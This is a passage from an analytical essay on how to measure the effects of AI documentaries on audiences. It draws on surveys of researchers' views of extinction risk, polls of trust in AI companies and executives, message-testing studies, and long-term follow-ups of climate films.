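A writer could quote the second row to call extinction a mainstream concern or the third to call it a fringe one, but both rows could describe the same people. A researcher might think there is a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity at some point, and be certain that it is already spreading false news. Her estimate would put her among the researchers most worried about extinction, but if asked what worries her most, she may well say misinformation, because she sees it every day.

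The rest of the title of Karanam's article, "Our survey suggests not", is too strong. The survey found that few researchers name extinction first, but it did not ask how likely they think extinction is. It also put related fears in separate categories. Another 4.0% of answers concerned keeping AI under human control, 2.0% concerned advanced AI and 1.0% the loss of human agency. Even if no answer was counted twice, these and the extinction answers total about 10%, so the basic finding stands.

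The five-year limit in the last question also made experts less likely to pick extinction, which many people expect later if at all. No single risk drew wide agreement among the experts. If they had each picked three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5% would have picked any given risk, and only about twice that share picked the most popular one.

The first row shows real disagreement too. Half of the researchers answered 5% or less, so for the mean to reach 16.2% the upper half must have averaged at least 27%:

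16.2 = ½ × (at most 5) + ½ × (at least 27.4)

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that the probability question invited speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. That is a good reason not to treat 5% as a measurement of the danger, but a weaker one for ignoring the answers as a record of opinion, since anyone who thought the idea baseless could have answered zero. The answers are also three years old. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the results of the 2024 round as "coming soon", and Kestin and Soares point out that AI had advanced considerably since the 2023 survey.

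Expert opinion on the chance of extinction from AI resembles Koehler's divided questions more than it resembles climate change, so showing both sides is unlikely to hide a consensus. But Koehler's participants saw the true figures, and a film's audience usually doesn't. Viewers who hear mainly from people certain of doom and people certain of abundance could reasonably conclude that most experts are certain of one outcome or the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AI to kill everyone, which puts his estimate far above both averages. Nirit Weiss-Blatt is right that his prediction is unusual, though it is not unusual for experts to worry that AI could cause extinction.

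Experts may well be close to unanimous on narrower questions. For example, no one seriously disputes that image generators learn from existing pictures. The evidence on false balance applies fully to such questions, so an evaluator should judge balance one claim at a time.

Telling audiences what experts in general think worked as a correction for climate change, but such a statement is harder to write for AI. A caption could accurately state that half of researchers put the chance of extinction at 5% or less, that more than a third put it at 10% or more, or that about 3% name it as their main worry. These three captions would probably leave audiences with quite different impressions.

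### Does extinction fail to mobilise people?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of human extinction. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which had already polled people in five countries on their attitudes to AI. Their two co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four accept that AI could cause human extinction and want governments to regulate it, so they had no obvious wish for warnings about extinction to fail.

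A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did very well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, followed by inequality and mental health. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

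The method, called best-worst scaling, ranks messages well because people can't rate everything highly. But it measures which message people prefer, and nobody in the survey had to sign or send anything. It also can't show whether the lowest-ranked message works. Suppose a man would sign a petition after reading any of the four messages on his screen. He still has to name one as the least likely to move him, and his answer looks the same as that of someone whom none of the four would move.

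Other figures in the same paper suggest this problem. In various polls, about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In Seismic's own survey, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but people do not seem much less concerned about extinction-like risks than about these other risks until they have to choose between them.

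With only three messages per theme, one badly chosen message can also pull down the average. One about an AI therapist did so poorly that removing it raised the mental health theme's score to zero, meaning that people chose the other two messages as best about as often as worst. The scores don't show a weakness of the winning theme, jobs. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

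Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor result for extinction by saying that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that this applies to AI. The first explanation also fits poorly with the large review by Tannenbaum and colleagues, which found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired.

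The best evidence on the other side is Johanna's experiment, in which the frightening article produced the largest increase in support for pausing some AI development. The experiment had a control group, so it measured the effect of a warning by itself rather than its rank against five other themes. Hoes and Gilardi's catastrophe headlines also changed beliefs, and the Harvard talk probably did too.

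These results are compatible with the message test. A warning about extinction can raise support for a pause among people who read it, and those same people may still say that a message about their children would be more likely to make them write to a senator. None of these studies shows that either kind of message leads to more letters. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their article focuses on capability, likelihood and impact, so readers interested in mobilisation would need to look at the supplementary material and data.

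A better test would show each person one message, offer a real petition and count the signatures. If 5% signed after one message and 7% after another, the researchers would need about 2,200 people per message to detect the difference reliably. They should also look for messages that bring in a few very active volunteers. Such a message may help a campaign more than one that mildly pleases everybody, but best-worst scores averaged over the population could hide that.

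### People who belong to neither camp

A story about dreamers and doomers tends to leave out people who think both are wrong. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna took that position in Scientific American in 2023. They argued that too much AI research comes from company laboratories or from academics with industry money, and that much of it is junk science that can't be reproduced. One of their examples was a 155-page Microsoft paper that claimed to find signs of general intelligence in GPT-4. AI has advanced so much since then that the charge that its abilities are invented is much weaker, but their objection to who funds the research doesn't depend on how capable the systems are.

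Such critics are not rare. In the University College London survey, 5.1% of researchers' answers about their main worry mentioned hype, compared with 3.4% for existential risk. *The AI Doc* includes Bender and Timnit Gebru, but it spends more time on the dispute between dreamers and doomers. The format also tends to leave out people in between, such as a researcher who expects AI to be useful, gives extinction a 5% chance and worries mostly about privacy.

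None of the experiments above tested the effect of adding a critic who rejects both camps to a film. The closest experiment is another of Koehler's, on film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked each of ten films. Some also read the most positive and most negative reviews of each film, and others read two typical ones. Those who read the extreme reviews rated agreement among the critics lower (2.53 on the same scale) than those who saw only the numbers (3.63), while those who read typical reviews rated it higher (4.48).

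If that carries over to AI, replacing some of the most extreme speakers with typical researchers would make the field look more united, perhaps more than it is. A critic like Bender might have the opposite effect, since she would add a third position. Or she might have little effect unless she answers the others directly, as the supporters of vaccination did in the mock debates. A distributor could test this by randomly assigning viewers to two cuts of a film, one with such critics and one without. The survey afterwards should ask viewers to guess what share of AI researchers think extinction is at least 10% likely, so that the distributor can compare their guesses with a real figure.

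## Measuring trust in the builders

A film can make people trust a builder more and fear AI more at the same time. In *The AI Doc*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that nobody can stop the train. A viewer may admire him for admitting this and also conclude that the danger is greater than she had thought. A poll that asks only how worried she is will not measure her admiration for him.

Her trust is mixed too. She believes what Amodei tells her, but she doubts that he can keep the technology under control.

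### Competence, honesty and shared values

The psychologist Michael Siegrist distinguishes social trust from confidence. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* summarises his account: people feel social trust in an institution when they judge that its intentions and values are similar to their own, and confidence when its past performance suggests that things will go as expected. In the model that Siegrist developed with Timothy Earle, social trust also affects confidence, so someone who thinks a company shares her values will probably judge its record more favourably. In an example from *Trust and the communication of flood risks*, residents may believe that their local authority would do everything in its power to protect them but still doubt that it can build the right defences.

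Honesty comes from a different definition of trust, which *Communicating Risk in the Age of Misinformation* found to be common in research on risk. Under this definition, trusting people means expecting them to be competent, honest and benevolent. A study of builders needs a separate question about honesty, because builders can be frank about a risk that they can't control or don't mind running.

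Existing surveys contain a question close to each part. Two of these questions come from the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, the source of the data in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*. The third comes from a poll by the research company Morning Consult, described in *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026).

| Part of trust | A question that would measure it | Closest existing question |
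| --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | How confident are you that AI companies can keep their systems under control? | Can an AI's creators "control all current and future versions" of it? (AIMS) |
| Honesty | If an AI company found a serious danger in its product, would it tell the public? | Are AI companies "upfront about the limitations and potential risks of their products"? (Morning Consult) |
| Shared values | Do the leaders of AI companies care about the same things as you? | Do the creators of large language models "put safety over profits"? (AIMS) |

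Many polls ask about trust in general instead. In November 2026 YouGov asked Americans, "How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?" Some respondents may be rating the leaders' honesty, and others their competence.

An average can hide a change in trust, just as it can with perceived risk. The AIMS researchers scored trust in the industry by combining answers to the two questions in the table and a general question about companies. They counted "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7. If a film persuades a viewer that the builders mean well but have lost control, her answer about safety and profits could go from no to yes and her answer about control from yes to no, leaving her score the same.

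Siegrist also distinguishes general trust, a character trait that leads some people to trust almost everyone. In a study without random assignment, an evaluator should therefore ask respondents whether they think most people can be trusted, because the film's audience may have been more trusting than the comparison group to begin with.

### How trust and perceived risk are related

Few people can judge for themselves whether an AI system is safe, so they may rely on their opinion of the people in charge. *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* describes trust as a cue people use to decide whether a hazard is manageable. Consistent with this, *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance* reports that people who trusted those responsible for genetically modified food saw more benefits in it and fewer risks.

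The AIMS survey found the same pattern for AI among 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023. People who trusted AI companies more saw less risk in AI (a correlation of −0.39). Asked whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, only about 22% said yes, while 49% said no and 29% were not sure. These shares follow from the average answer (3.19) and standard deviation (2.40), because the question had only three possible answers.

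The researchers then estimated how support for regulation varied with trust and perceived risk, adjusting for trust in AI technologies and for age, sex, politics and other characteristics. The table shows the difference in support, in standard deviations, when trust or perceived risk was one standard deviation higher.

| | Slowing AI development | Banning advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 |
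| The same, adjusted for perceived risk | −0.14 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| The same, adjusted for perceived risk | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |

Adjusting for perceived risk roughly halves the link between trust in companies and opposition to a slowdown, and removes the link with opposition to a ban. The researchers suggest that trust in companies may matter mostly because it lowers perceived risk. In that case, a film that damaged trust in OpenAI would make AI seem more dangerous to viewers, who would then want more regulation.

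But the numbers would look the same if the influence ran the other way. People who already think AI is dangerous may distrust whoever builds it and also want it slowed down. In that case, a film that damaged trust in OpenAI might not increase support for regulation. A general liking or dislike of new technology might also drive all three answers. The researchers say they could not test cause and effect with these data. In *Trust and Risk Perception* (2021), a review of the field, Siegrist concluded that most studies of trust use surveys that provide limited information about causality, and called for more experiments.

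A panel survey would help a little. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 1,241 Americans who answered questions about AI in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. The questions did not cover trust in AI companies, but one more question would have let researchers check whether distrustful people later became more worried, or whether worried people became more distrustful. Four months is a long gap, though. If a loss of trust makes people worry within days, both changes will have happened by the second interview, and researchers won't be able to tell which came first.

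An experiment could test whether losing trust in AI's builders makes people think AI is more dangerous. Researchers could tell a random half of participants that an AI company had broken a promise unrelated to safety, such as one about pay, and then ask everyone how dangerous AI is. If the half who heard about the broken promise rated AI as more dangerous, lower trust would be the likely cause. An experiment with a whole film can't separate the effect of trust, because the film tells viewers about the builders and the danger at the same time.

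People who trusted companies also tended to trust government (a correlation of 0.50), but the two kinds of trust were associated with opposite views on regulation. If the links before adjusting for risk were causal, and a cynical film lowered both kinds of trust by one standard deviation, support for a slowdown would change by 0.27 − 0.23 = +0.04, almost nothing, and support for a ban would fall by 0.09. Filmmakers who want viewers to press their representatives for a law therefore have a reason not to present politicians as hopeless.

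### Trust in AI companies in 2026

Recent polls give very different figures for trust in AI companies, mostly because they ask about different things. Morning Consult asks whether people trust each AI brand "to do the right thing". *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll for the campaign group Demand Progress, asked 2,257 likely voters whether they trusted AI companies "to adequately prioritize safety". *AI Toplines* (2026), from AIPI, an advocacy group that favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters whether companies or the government should lead on safety standards.

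| Question | Date | Trust | Distrust | No opinion or not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do the right thing: average of the leading AI brands | March–April 2026 | 25% | 17% | 58% |
| Do the right thing: OpenAI | March–April 2026 | 32% | 23% | 44% |
| Do the right thing: Anthropic | March–April 2026 | 17% | 9% | 73% |
| Adequately prioritise safety: AI companies | November 2025 | 12% | 70% | 19% |
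| Who should lead on safety standards? | June 2026 | 24% (companies) | 62% (government) | 14% |

Trust exceeds distrust by 8 points on the brand question, but distrust exceeds trust by 58 points on the safety question. People asked about Gemini may think of a helpful product on their phones, while people asked about safety think about the company's motives. The brand question also offers a "no opinion" option, which most people choose. A film could easily change the safety figures without changing the brand figures, or the reverse.

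The safety figures look worse than those from 2023, when about 22% of respondents thought the creators of language models put safety over profits. But the two surveys differed in wording and in who took them, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Low trust doesn't always mean high distrust. In Morning Consult's poll of 1,048 adults in May 2026, only 12% agreed that AI companies' leaders are "generally credible and trustworthy", and 13% agreed that the companies are upfront about risks. Laughlin calls the 12% figure a red flag. But only 28% agreed that the companies "are run by people who are not trustworthy", so at least 60% agreed with neither statement about the companies' leaders.

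As with the safety question, other polls found low trust. Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* reports that only 15% of Americans in an Anthropic survey trusted AI companies with decisions about developing and using AI. In November 2026, the Pew Research Center found that 33% of Americans had confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's interest, the lowest figure for any group it asked about (Ludwig, 2026, *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*).

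Views of OpenAI have also split by party. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the most visible companies, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. Axios (2026) reported that the gap had grown to 12 points by 2026. If a film about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attracts mostly Democrats, its audience will distrust him more than the public does before the film starts.

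### Opinions of particular leaders

In April 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 2,000 US adults, "How favorable or unfavorable is your opinion of each of the following technology executives?" It published the answers in short reports titled *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is*, *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is*, *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is* and *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk*.

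| | Favourable | Unfavourable | Neither | Not familiar with him |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | 18% | 28% | 24% | 31% |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | 12% | 13% | 24% | 50% |
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | 18% | 12% | 25% | 45% |
| Elon Musk (Tesla, SpaceX, X) | 34% | 47% | 16% | 2% |

These figures measure liking, which may be a poor guide to trust. Three-quarters of Americans had no view of Amodei either way, so a two-hour portrait could form their first impression of him. A film about Musk would have less influence because nearly everybody has already made up their mind about him.

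A poll without a "don't know" option can record unfamiliarity as distrust. In August 2026, CNBC and Generation Lab gave about 1,000 people aged 18 to 34 a list of nine technology leaders and asked, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, reported that 69% did not trust Altman and 70% did not trust Musk. According to TechSpot, 31% trusted Altman and 30% trusted Musk. Each man's figures add up to 100%, so respondents apparently couldn't say that they didn't know. Nearly a third of the adults in Verasight's poll were not familiar with Altman, and some of the young people had probably never heard of him either and chose "don't trust" because the only other choice was "trust". That may be why he did about as badly as Musk here, although far fewer of Verasight's adults viewed him unfavourably (28%, against 47% for Musk). The age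 difference could also be part of the reason.

None of these reports gives a figure for Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Anyone studying how *The Thinking Game* affected his reputation will probably have to collect baseline figures themselves.

An evaluator should report the share of viewers with no opinion alongside the other answers. Suppose 12 out of 100 viewers like Amodei before a film, 13 dislike him and 75 have no view, and afterwards 35 like him, 30 dislike him and 35 have no view. (The second set of numbers is invented.) His publicist could say that his popularity had almost tripled, and a critic could say that his unpopularity had more than doubled, when the film had mostly made him better known.

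### Builders who warn about their own products

Several builders say publicly that AI could be catastrophic while continuing to build it. One view is that these warnings earn them trust, because people expect a company to praise its products and tend to believe a speaker who has something to lose. In a 1966 experiment that supports this view, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a convicted criminal was much more persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power than when he argued for giving them less.

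The opposing view is that the warnings are a kind of advertising. A product that might end the world must be very powerful, and investors and customers may want it for that reason. Emily Bender and Decca Muldowney's complaint about "doomer-booster" hype is a version of this argument. On this view, the speaker loses nothing by giving the warning, so the audience can't use it to judge his honesty.

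Not everyone in the industry seems to think the warnings are good for business. In April 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric, according to Angelo (2026) in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*. Angelo's examples include Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Huang has called the backlash against AI "extremely hurtful" and blamed it on "doomers", according to Futurism's *Does Not Computer*. This is only weak evidence against the advertising view, because the same warning could put off the public and still impress investors.

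The polls don't show how warnings about AI affect trust in the builders either. Anthropic, whose chief executive, Amodei, is known for his warnings, came 15th in the Axios Harris ranking, a strong result for an AI company. But Nvidia's Huang, who complains about such warnings, has more admirers than critics, while opinion on Amodei is evenly split. The two companies also differ in too many other ways for either comparison to isolate the effect of the warnings.

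The most direct evidence comes from Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), for which 1,087 US adults recorded spoken answers in March and April. The interviewers quoted Musk's statement that the danger of AI is "much greater than the danger of nuclear warheads" and asked, "Do you trust Elon Musk to manage the risks posed by AI?" Many people took the warning seriously, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. Several pointed out, without prompting, that he is building the technology he warns about. So people can believe a warning without gaining much trust in the person who gives it. Musk is an awkward test case, though, because people already had strong feelings about him.

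Participants in the same study responded more favourably to something Anthropic had done. The interviewers told them that the company had refused to let the US military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had then blacklisted it. People from both parties praised the refusal, and some saw the blacklisting as proof that Anthropic was right. This fits the idea that people give credit for acting against one's own interest when the sacrifice is obvious. A warning in an interview involves no such obvious sacrifice. However, the question's wording favoured Anthropic, and nobody heard a version in which the company gave the same opinion without losing anything.

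None of these polls varied the speaker while keeping the words the same, as a proper test would. Researchers could run such a test with a one-sentence statement from May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did many independent scientists, including Yoshua Bengio. Researchers could show everyone the statement and tell a random half that Altman signed it and the other half that Bengio did, without deceiving anyone. They could then compare how much each group believed the warning and how honest they thought its signatory was.

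That would show who is more convincing, but not whether a builder gains trust by warning instead of reassuring. To test that, researchers need four groups, each given either a warning or a reassurance from either a builder or an independent scientist. If speaking against their own interest makes people seem more honest, warning instead of reassuring should raise the builder's honesty score more than the scientist's. If the advertising view is right, the builder's warning should also make his products seem more powerful, and this could happen alongside the gain in perceived honesty.

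Such a test needs many people, because it compares two differences. Say that honesty is rated on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.72, the figure for general trust in companies in the AIMS survey, and that the researchers want to detect an effect of 0.3 points:

people in each of the four groups = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.72² / 0.3² ≈ 1,030

That is about 4,100 people in all, compared with about 1,030 for a simple comparison of two groups. A study of that size is affordable with a short text or clip but would be expensive with a feature film.

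### What a film about one prisoner changed

The film *Just Mercy* (2019) tells the true story of Walter McMillian, a Black logger from Alabama who spent six years on death row for a murder he did not commit. DW's *How watching movies can change political views* (2024) describes a 2024 study of the film's effects by Marianne Reddan of Stanford University and her colleagues. After watching the film, participants scored higher on a test of empathy towards men who had been in prison. The test included how well they understood the emotions of a former prisoner they had never met, so the effect extended beyond McMillian. It appeared among people on both the political left and right.

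Viewers also became more supportive of reforms such as spending taxes on education in prisons, and more opposed to the death penalty. They were 7.7% more likely than the control group to sign a petition for criminal justice reform. That figure could be a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If 20% of the control group signed, 21.5% of viewers did under the first reading and 27.7% under the second. Reddan told DW that preliminary evidence suggested some of the effects lasted at least three months.

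A story about one person can change views of a whole group, which is the finding most likely to carry over to AI. Someone who comes to sympathise with Altman as an anxious father-to-be might think better of other AI executives too. José Cañas Bajo, a film researcher who was not involved in the study, told DW that filmmakers can also use the same techniques to create antipathy, and that some crime documentaries feed demands for harsher punishment. *Artificial*, which presents Altman as a schemer, might therefore damage trust in people who had nothing to do with the events it shows, though the experiment did not test this.

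The effect on policy is much less likely to carry over. McMillian was the victim of the system the reforms would change, so sympathy for him is a reason to support them. New laws would restrict an AI executive, so sympathy for him might make viewers more lenient. A closer comparison for *Artificial* would be whether people who saw *Just Mercy* came to trust police and prosecutors less.

Empathy is also different from trust. A viewer may understand how frightened Altman is about the future and still think he is the wrong person to be in charge of it. She may also be wrong to trust him even if the film portrayed his feelings accurately and she understood them.

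An evaluator could test how far such an effect spreads by asking the same three trust questions about the executive in the film, an executive who isn't in it and AI companies in general. If *Artificial* lowers trust only in Altman, viewers have probably learned something about him alone. If it lowers trust in Hassabis by nearly as much, they are treating Altman as typical of the people who build AI. To see whether that distrust leads anyone to act, the evaluator could then offer viewers a real petition for a law covering every AI company, like the prison reform petition Reddan's team used.

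## Checking whether a change lasts: evidence from climate films

The people who heard Nate Soares speak at Harvard gave their final answers right after the talk, so nobody knows what they thought a month later. Researchers have followed audiences of climate films for longer, in one case for about 15 months. Those films, like many about AI, warn of a danger that lies mostly in the future, and their makers want viewers to act on it.

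### Why a survey in the foyer overstates the effect

*The Age of Stupid*, a 2009 British film, mixes documentary with fiction. An old man living in the ruined world of 2055 watches footage from 2008 and asks why nobody stopped climate change in time. The filmmakers said they wanted "to turn 250 million viewers into climate activists". Howell (2011), in *Lights, camera … action?*, surveyed 241 people at an Edinburgh cinema just before and just after they saw the film.

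In the second questionnaire, 52% said the film had made them a lot more concerned about climate change, and another 30% said a bit more. But the share who called themselves "very concerned" rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The scale explains part of this, because anyone who ticked the top answer before the film could not tick a higher one afterwards. Howell therefore also asked the direct question, but she warns that viewers who sympathised with the film may have wanted to give it credit. An evaluator who asked only the direct question would have reported that the film raised concern in more than four-fifths of its audience.

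Sincere answers given in the foyer can also overstate a film's lasting effect. A viewer has just spent an hour and a half thinking about one subject, and she can promise to fly less without giving anything up until she plans a holiday. Ten weeks later, her other worries have returned, and researchers can ask whether she has booked a flight.

People also drop out of follow-ups, and Howell's most concerned viewers were the most likely to stay. Howell (2014), in *Investigating the long-term impacts of climate change communications on individuals' attitudes*, reports that 162 of the original viewers replied after 10–14 weeks and 104 after about 15 months. Of those 104, 86.5% had been very concerned before the film, compared with 81.7% of the full group. After 15 months, 78.8% of the 104 were very concerned. Comparing that figure with the full group's 81.7% would suggest a fall of three points,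 but the share among those who stayed fell by nearly eight. Even that fall could be due to chance. An evaluator should therefore compare each person only with their own earlier answers.

### A blockbuster that raised concern and lowered belief

Roland Emmerich's disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) reached many more people. In it, global warming shuts down an ocean current and quickly brings on a new ice age. For *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow*, Leiserowitz (2004) surveyed nationally representative samples of Americans a week before the release and again four weeks later, when the film had been in cinemas for three full weekends. Leiserowitz included extra people who had seen the film in the second survey, to compare viewers with non-viewers.

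In an essay that shares the film's title, Leiserowitz recalls that 83% of people who had seen *The Day After Tomorrow* said they were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who had not. Viewers were also more supportive of climate policy and more likely to say they would change their own behaviour. The surveys measured concern and intention but did not track what people later did.

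Many of these viewers had seen the film days or weeks earlier, so the gap does not just reflect how people felt as they left the cinema. Self-selection is a bigger problem. Leiserowitz adjusted for demographic and political differences, and viewers were still more concerned. But this adjustment treats two Democrats of the same age as alike even if one bought a ticket because she already worried about the climate. It would have been useful to ask people before the release whether they planned to see the film. If 80% of those planning to go had already been concerned, the film could account for only about three of the 11 points.

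Self-selection was probably milder for *The Day After Tomorrow* than for *The Age of Stupid*, at least in Europe. Howell notes that only 5% of a British audience went to the first film because of an interest in climate change or environmental films. About 36% of a German audience gave the climate as a reason, roughly as many as said they liked disaster movies. For *The Age of Stupid*, the figure was 78%.

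Leiserowitz concludes that a film can have "social impact at scale". About a tenth of the US population saw this one, so if it caused the whole 11-point difference, it would have raised national concern by about 1.1 points (0.10 × 11), too little for an ordinary poll to detect. He ran a third survey four months later to look for lasting effects, but his essay gives no separate figures from it.

In two European studies, researchers questioned the same people before and after they saw the film, and both studies found an effect its makers would not have wanted. Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, surveyed 300 people in Norwich, England. After the film, viewers were more concerned about climate change but less inclined to believe it would cause extreme events. Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004), in *Double Impact*, matched the answers of 1,118 people in six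 German cities. The share who thought climate change "very probable" fell from 42% to 26%, and most of those who changed their minds moved to "rather probable". But the share who thought humanity could still hold it back, at least partly, rose from 45% to 55%.

Reusswig and colleagues suspect that the audience had expected slow warming, so the sudden ice age on screen didn't match their idea of climate change and may have made them less sure it would happen. The researchers admit that this is speculative, but it is more plausible than the idea that people dismissed the film as fantasy, since only about 10% considered it purely fictional.

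In the United States, by contrast, viewers were more likely than non-viewers to expect more intense weather (over 80% compared with 72%). Both findings may be right, since the countries and questions differ. But the American figures come from two different groups of people, and those who already expected worse weather may have been more likely to see the film.

About four weeks later, the German researchers telephoned the viewers who had left a number and matched 101 of them to their earlier answers. Of the 99 who gave usable answers about probability, 48 called climate change very probable before the film, 30 straight afterwards and 33 on the telephone, so most of the drop had lasted.

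The number who thought climate protection was "not all that expensive" fell from 41 to 29 after the film, then rose to 52. Without a control group, nobody can tell whether the film, the news or the switch from paper to telephone surveys caused the reversal.

Leiserowitz also describes a study he did with Philip Solomon Hart of visits to six websites about global warming. Traffic was higher than usual from ten days before the film's release until 19 days after it. The study measured what people did, and it found that interest faded within three weeks of the release. The film itself can't explain the first ten days of higher traffic, because it had not yet opened.

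### From willingness to action after *An Inconvenient Truth*

In *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), Al Gore, the former US vice-president, gives an illustrated lecture on global warming. Across two studies, one of cinemagoers and one of students, Nolan (2010), in *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, found that watching the film increased knowledge of the causes of global warming, concern for the environment and willingness to cut emissions. But willingness straight after the film did not necessarily lead to action a month later, and according to The Conversation's *The truth about inconvenient truths*, few people had followed through.

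People may misremember or exaggerate what they have done. Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore effect*, avoided this problem by looking at purchases of voluntary carbon offsets, which are payments to have someone else cut emissions on the buyer's behalf. In the two months after the release, purchases in zip codes within ten miles of one where the film was playing rose by 50% relative to purchases elsewhere. For example, if purchases farther away had gone from 100 to 110, purchases near the film would have gone from 100 to about 165. (These numbers are invented.)

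The two sets of areas had similar buying patterns at other times, which makes it more likely that the film caused the difference. This is the best evidence from any of these studies that a climate film changed what people did. However, the data cover areas, not individual buyers, so they can't show that the buyers had seen the film. Local advertising and reviews may have prompted some of the purchases. A 50% rise can also mean only a few more buyers if few households were buying offsets before.

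The rise did not last. The Conversation reports no second rise a year later, when renewals by the new customers should have produced one. Buying an offset is also unusually easy, because it takes one payment and no change of habits. That fits the earlier finding that frightening messages work better when they recommend a one-time action.

### Fifteen months after *The Age of Stupid*

Straight after the film, viewers in Howell's study felt more motivated to act on climate change and more confident that they could do something about it. Both feelings had returned to their starting levels by the 10–14 week follow-up and had not risen again at 15 months.

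One belief, that it was worth lobbying politicians about climate change, became less common than it had been before the film. Among the 104 people who stayed in the study to the end, 89% held it before the film, 88% just after, 84% at the first follow-up and 80% at the last. Howell points out that a scandal over British MPs' expenses broke after the screenings. This could plausibly explain the drop, but she had no control group to test it. Studies of whether a film leads viewers to lobby politicians therefore also need to measure what non-viewers think of lobbying.

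The clearest test of whether people acted on their intentions concerned flying, which one character calls one of the worst things an ordinary person can do to the climate. At the first follow-up, 29 of 162 people said that because of the film they were planning or taking holidays without flying that year. Of the 20 who answered the final survey, nine had flown on holiday and 11 had not, almost exactly the even split Howell would have expected if the intention had made no difference.

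Twenty people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. If many more viewers had made the same promise, the share who kept it could plausibly have been from about 32% to 77%. Still, people who had decided for other reasons not to fly were clearly more likely than the rest to avoid flying. Some of them may have been short of money, and others may have been committed to the environment for longer.

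At both follow-ups, viewers also reported an average of 8.5 out of 13 greener habits, such as composting or eating less meat. But Howell had not asked about these habits before the film, partly to avoid suggesting them to viewers, so the scores show that behaviour was steady between the follow-ups but not whether the film had changed it.

Asking people why they acted did not solve this problem. The share who credited the film with making them turn down their heating rose from 9% at the first follow-up to 15% at the last. Howell found that for every action, a considerable number of people who had earlier given other reasons for doing it now credited the film. Some may have started doing more after the first follow-up, but it seems more likely that their memories had changed.

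### How much of the first change was left

The table shows the change from the starting point, both straight after each film and at follow-up. The figures for *The Age of Stupid* are for the 104 people who answered all four surveys, and the German figures are for the telephone group.

| Film and measure | Type | First change | Change from the start at follow-up | How much was left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
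| *The Age of Stupid*: very concerned | Concern | +3 points | −8 points after 15 months | None |
| *The Age of Stupid*: "I can do something" | Confidence | +5 points | −1 after 10–14 weeks, −3 after 15 months | None |
| *The Age of Stupid*: "I do as much as I can" | View of own effort | −14 points | −6 after 10–14 weeks, −2 after 15 months | About 40%, then 10% |
| *The Day After Tomorrow*, Germany: climate change very probable | Belief | −18 points | −15 points after four weeks | About 80% |
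| *The Day After Tomorrow*, Germany: protection not all that expensive | Belief | −12 points | +11 points after four weeks | None (reversed) |
| *An Inconvenient Truth*: willingness to cut emissions | Intention | Rose | Few had acted after one month | Not measured as a share |
| *An Inconvenient Truth*: carbon offsets bought near showings | Recorded behaviour | +50% | No second rise after a year | None visible |

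Several of the changes in concern and confidence are small enough to be chance, so "none" means only that no remaining gain was visible. The change in the third row is clearer. Right after the film, many people no longer felt that they were already doing all they could. That discomfort might have led them to do more, but it had mostly worn off by the last survey.

The most lasting change was the doubt about whether climate change would happen. One question put to 99 people is too little evidence for a general rule, but a film may well have a longer effect when it gives people a new picture of a danger than when it only makes them feel strongly about it.

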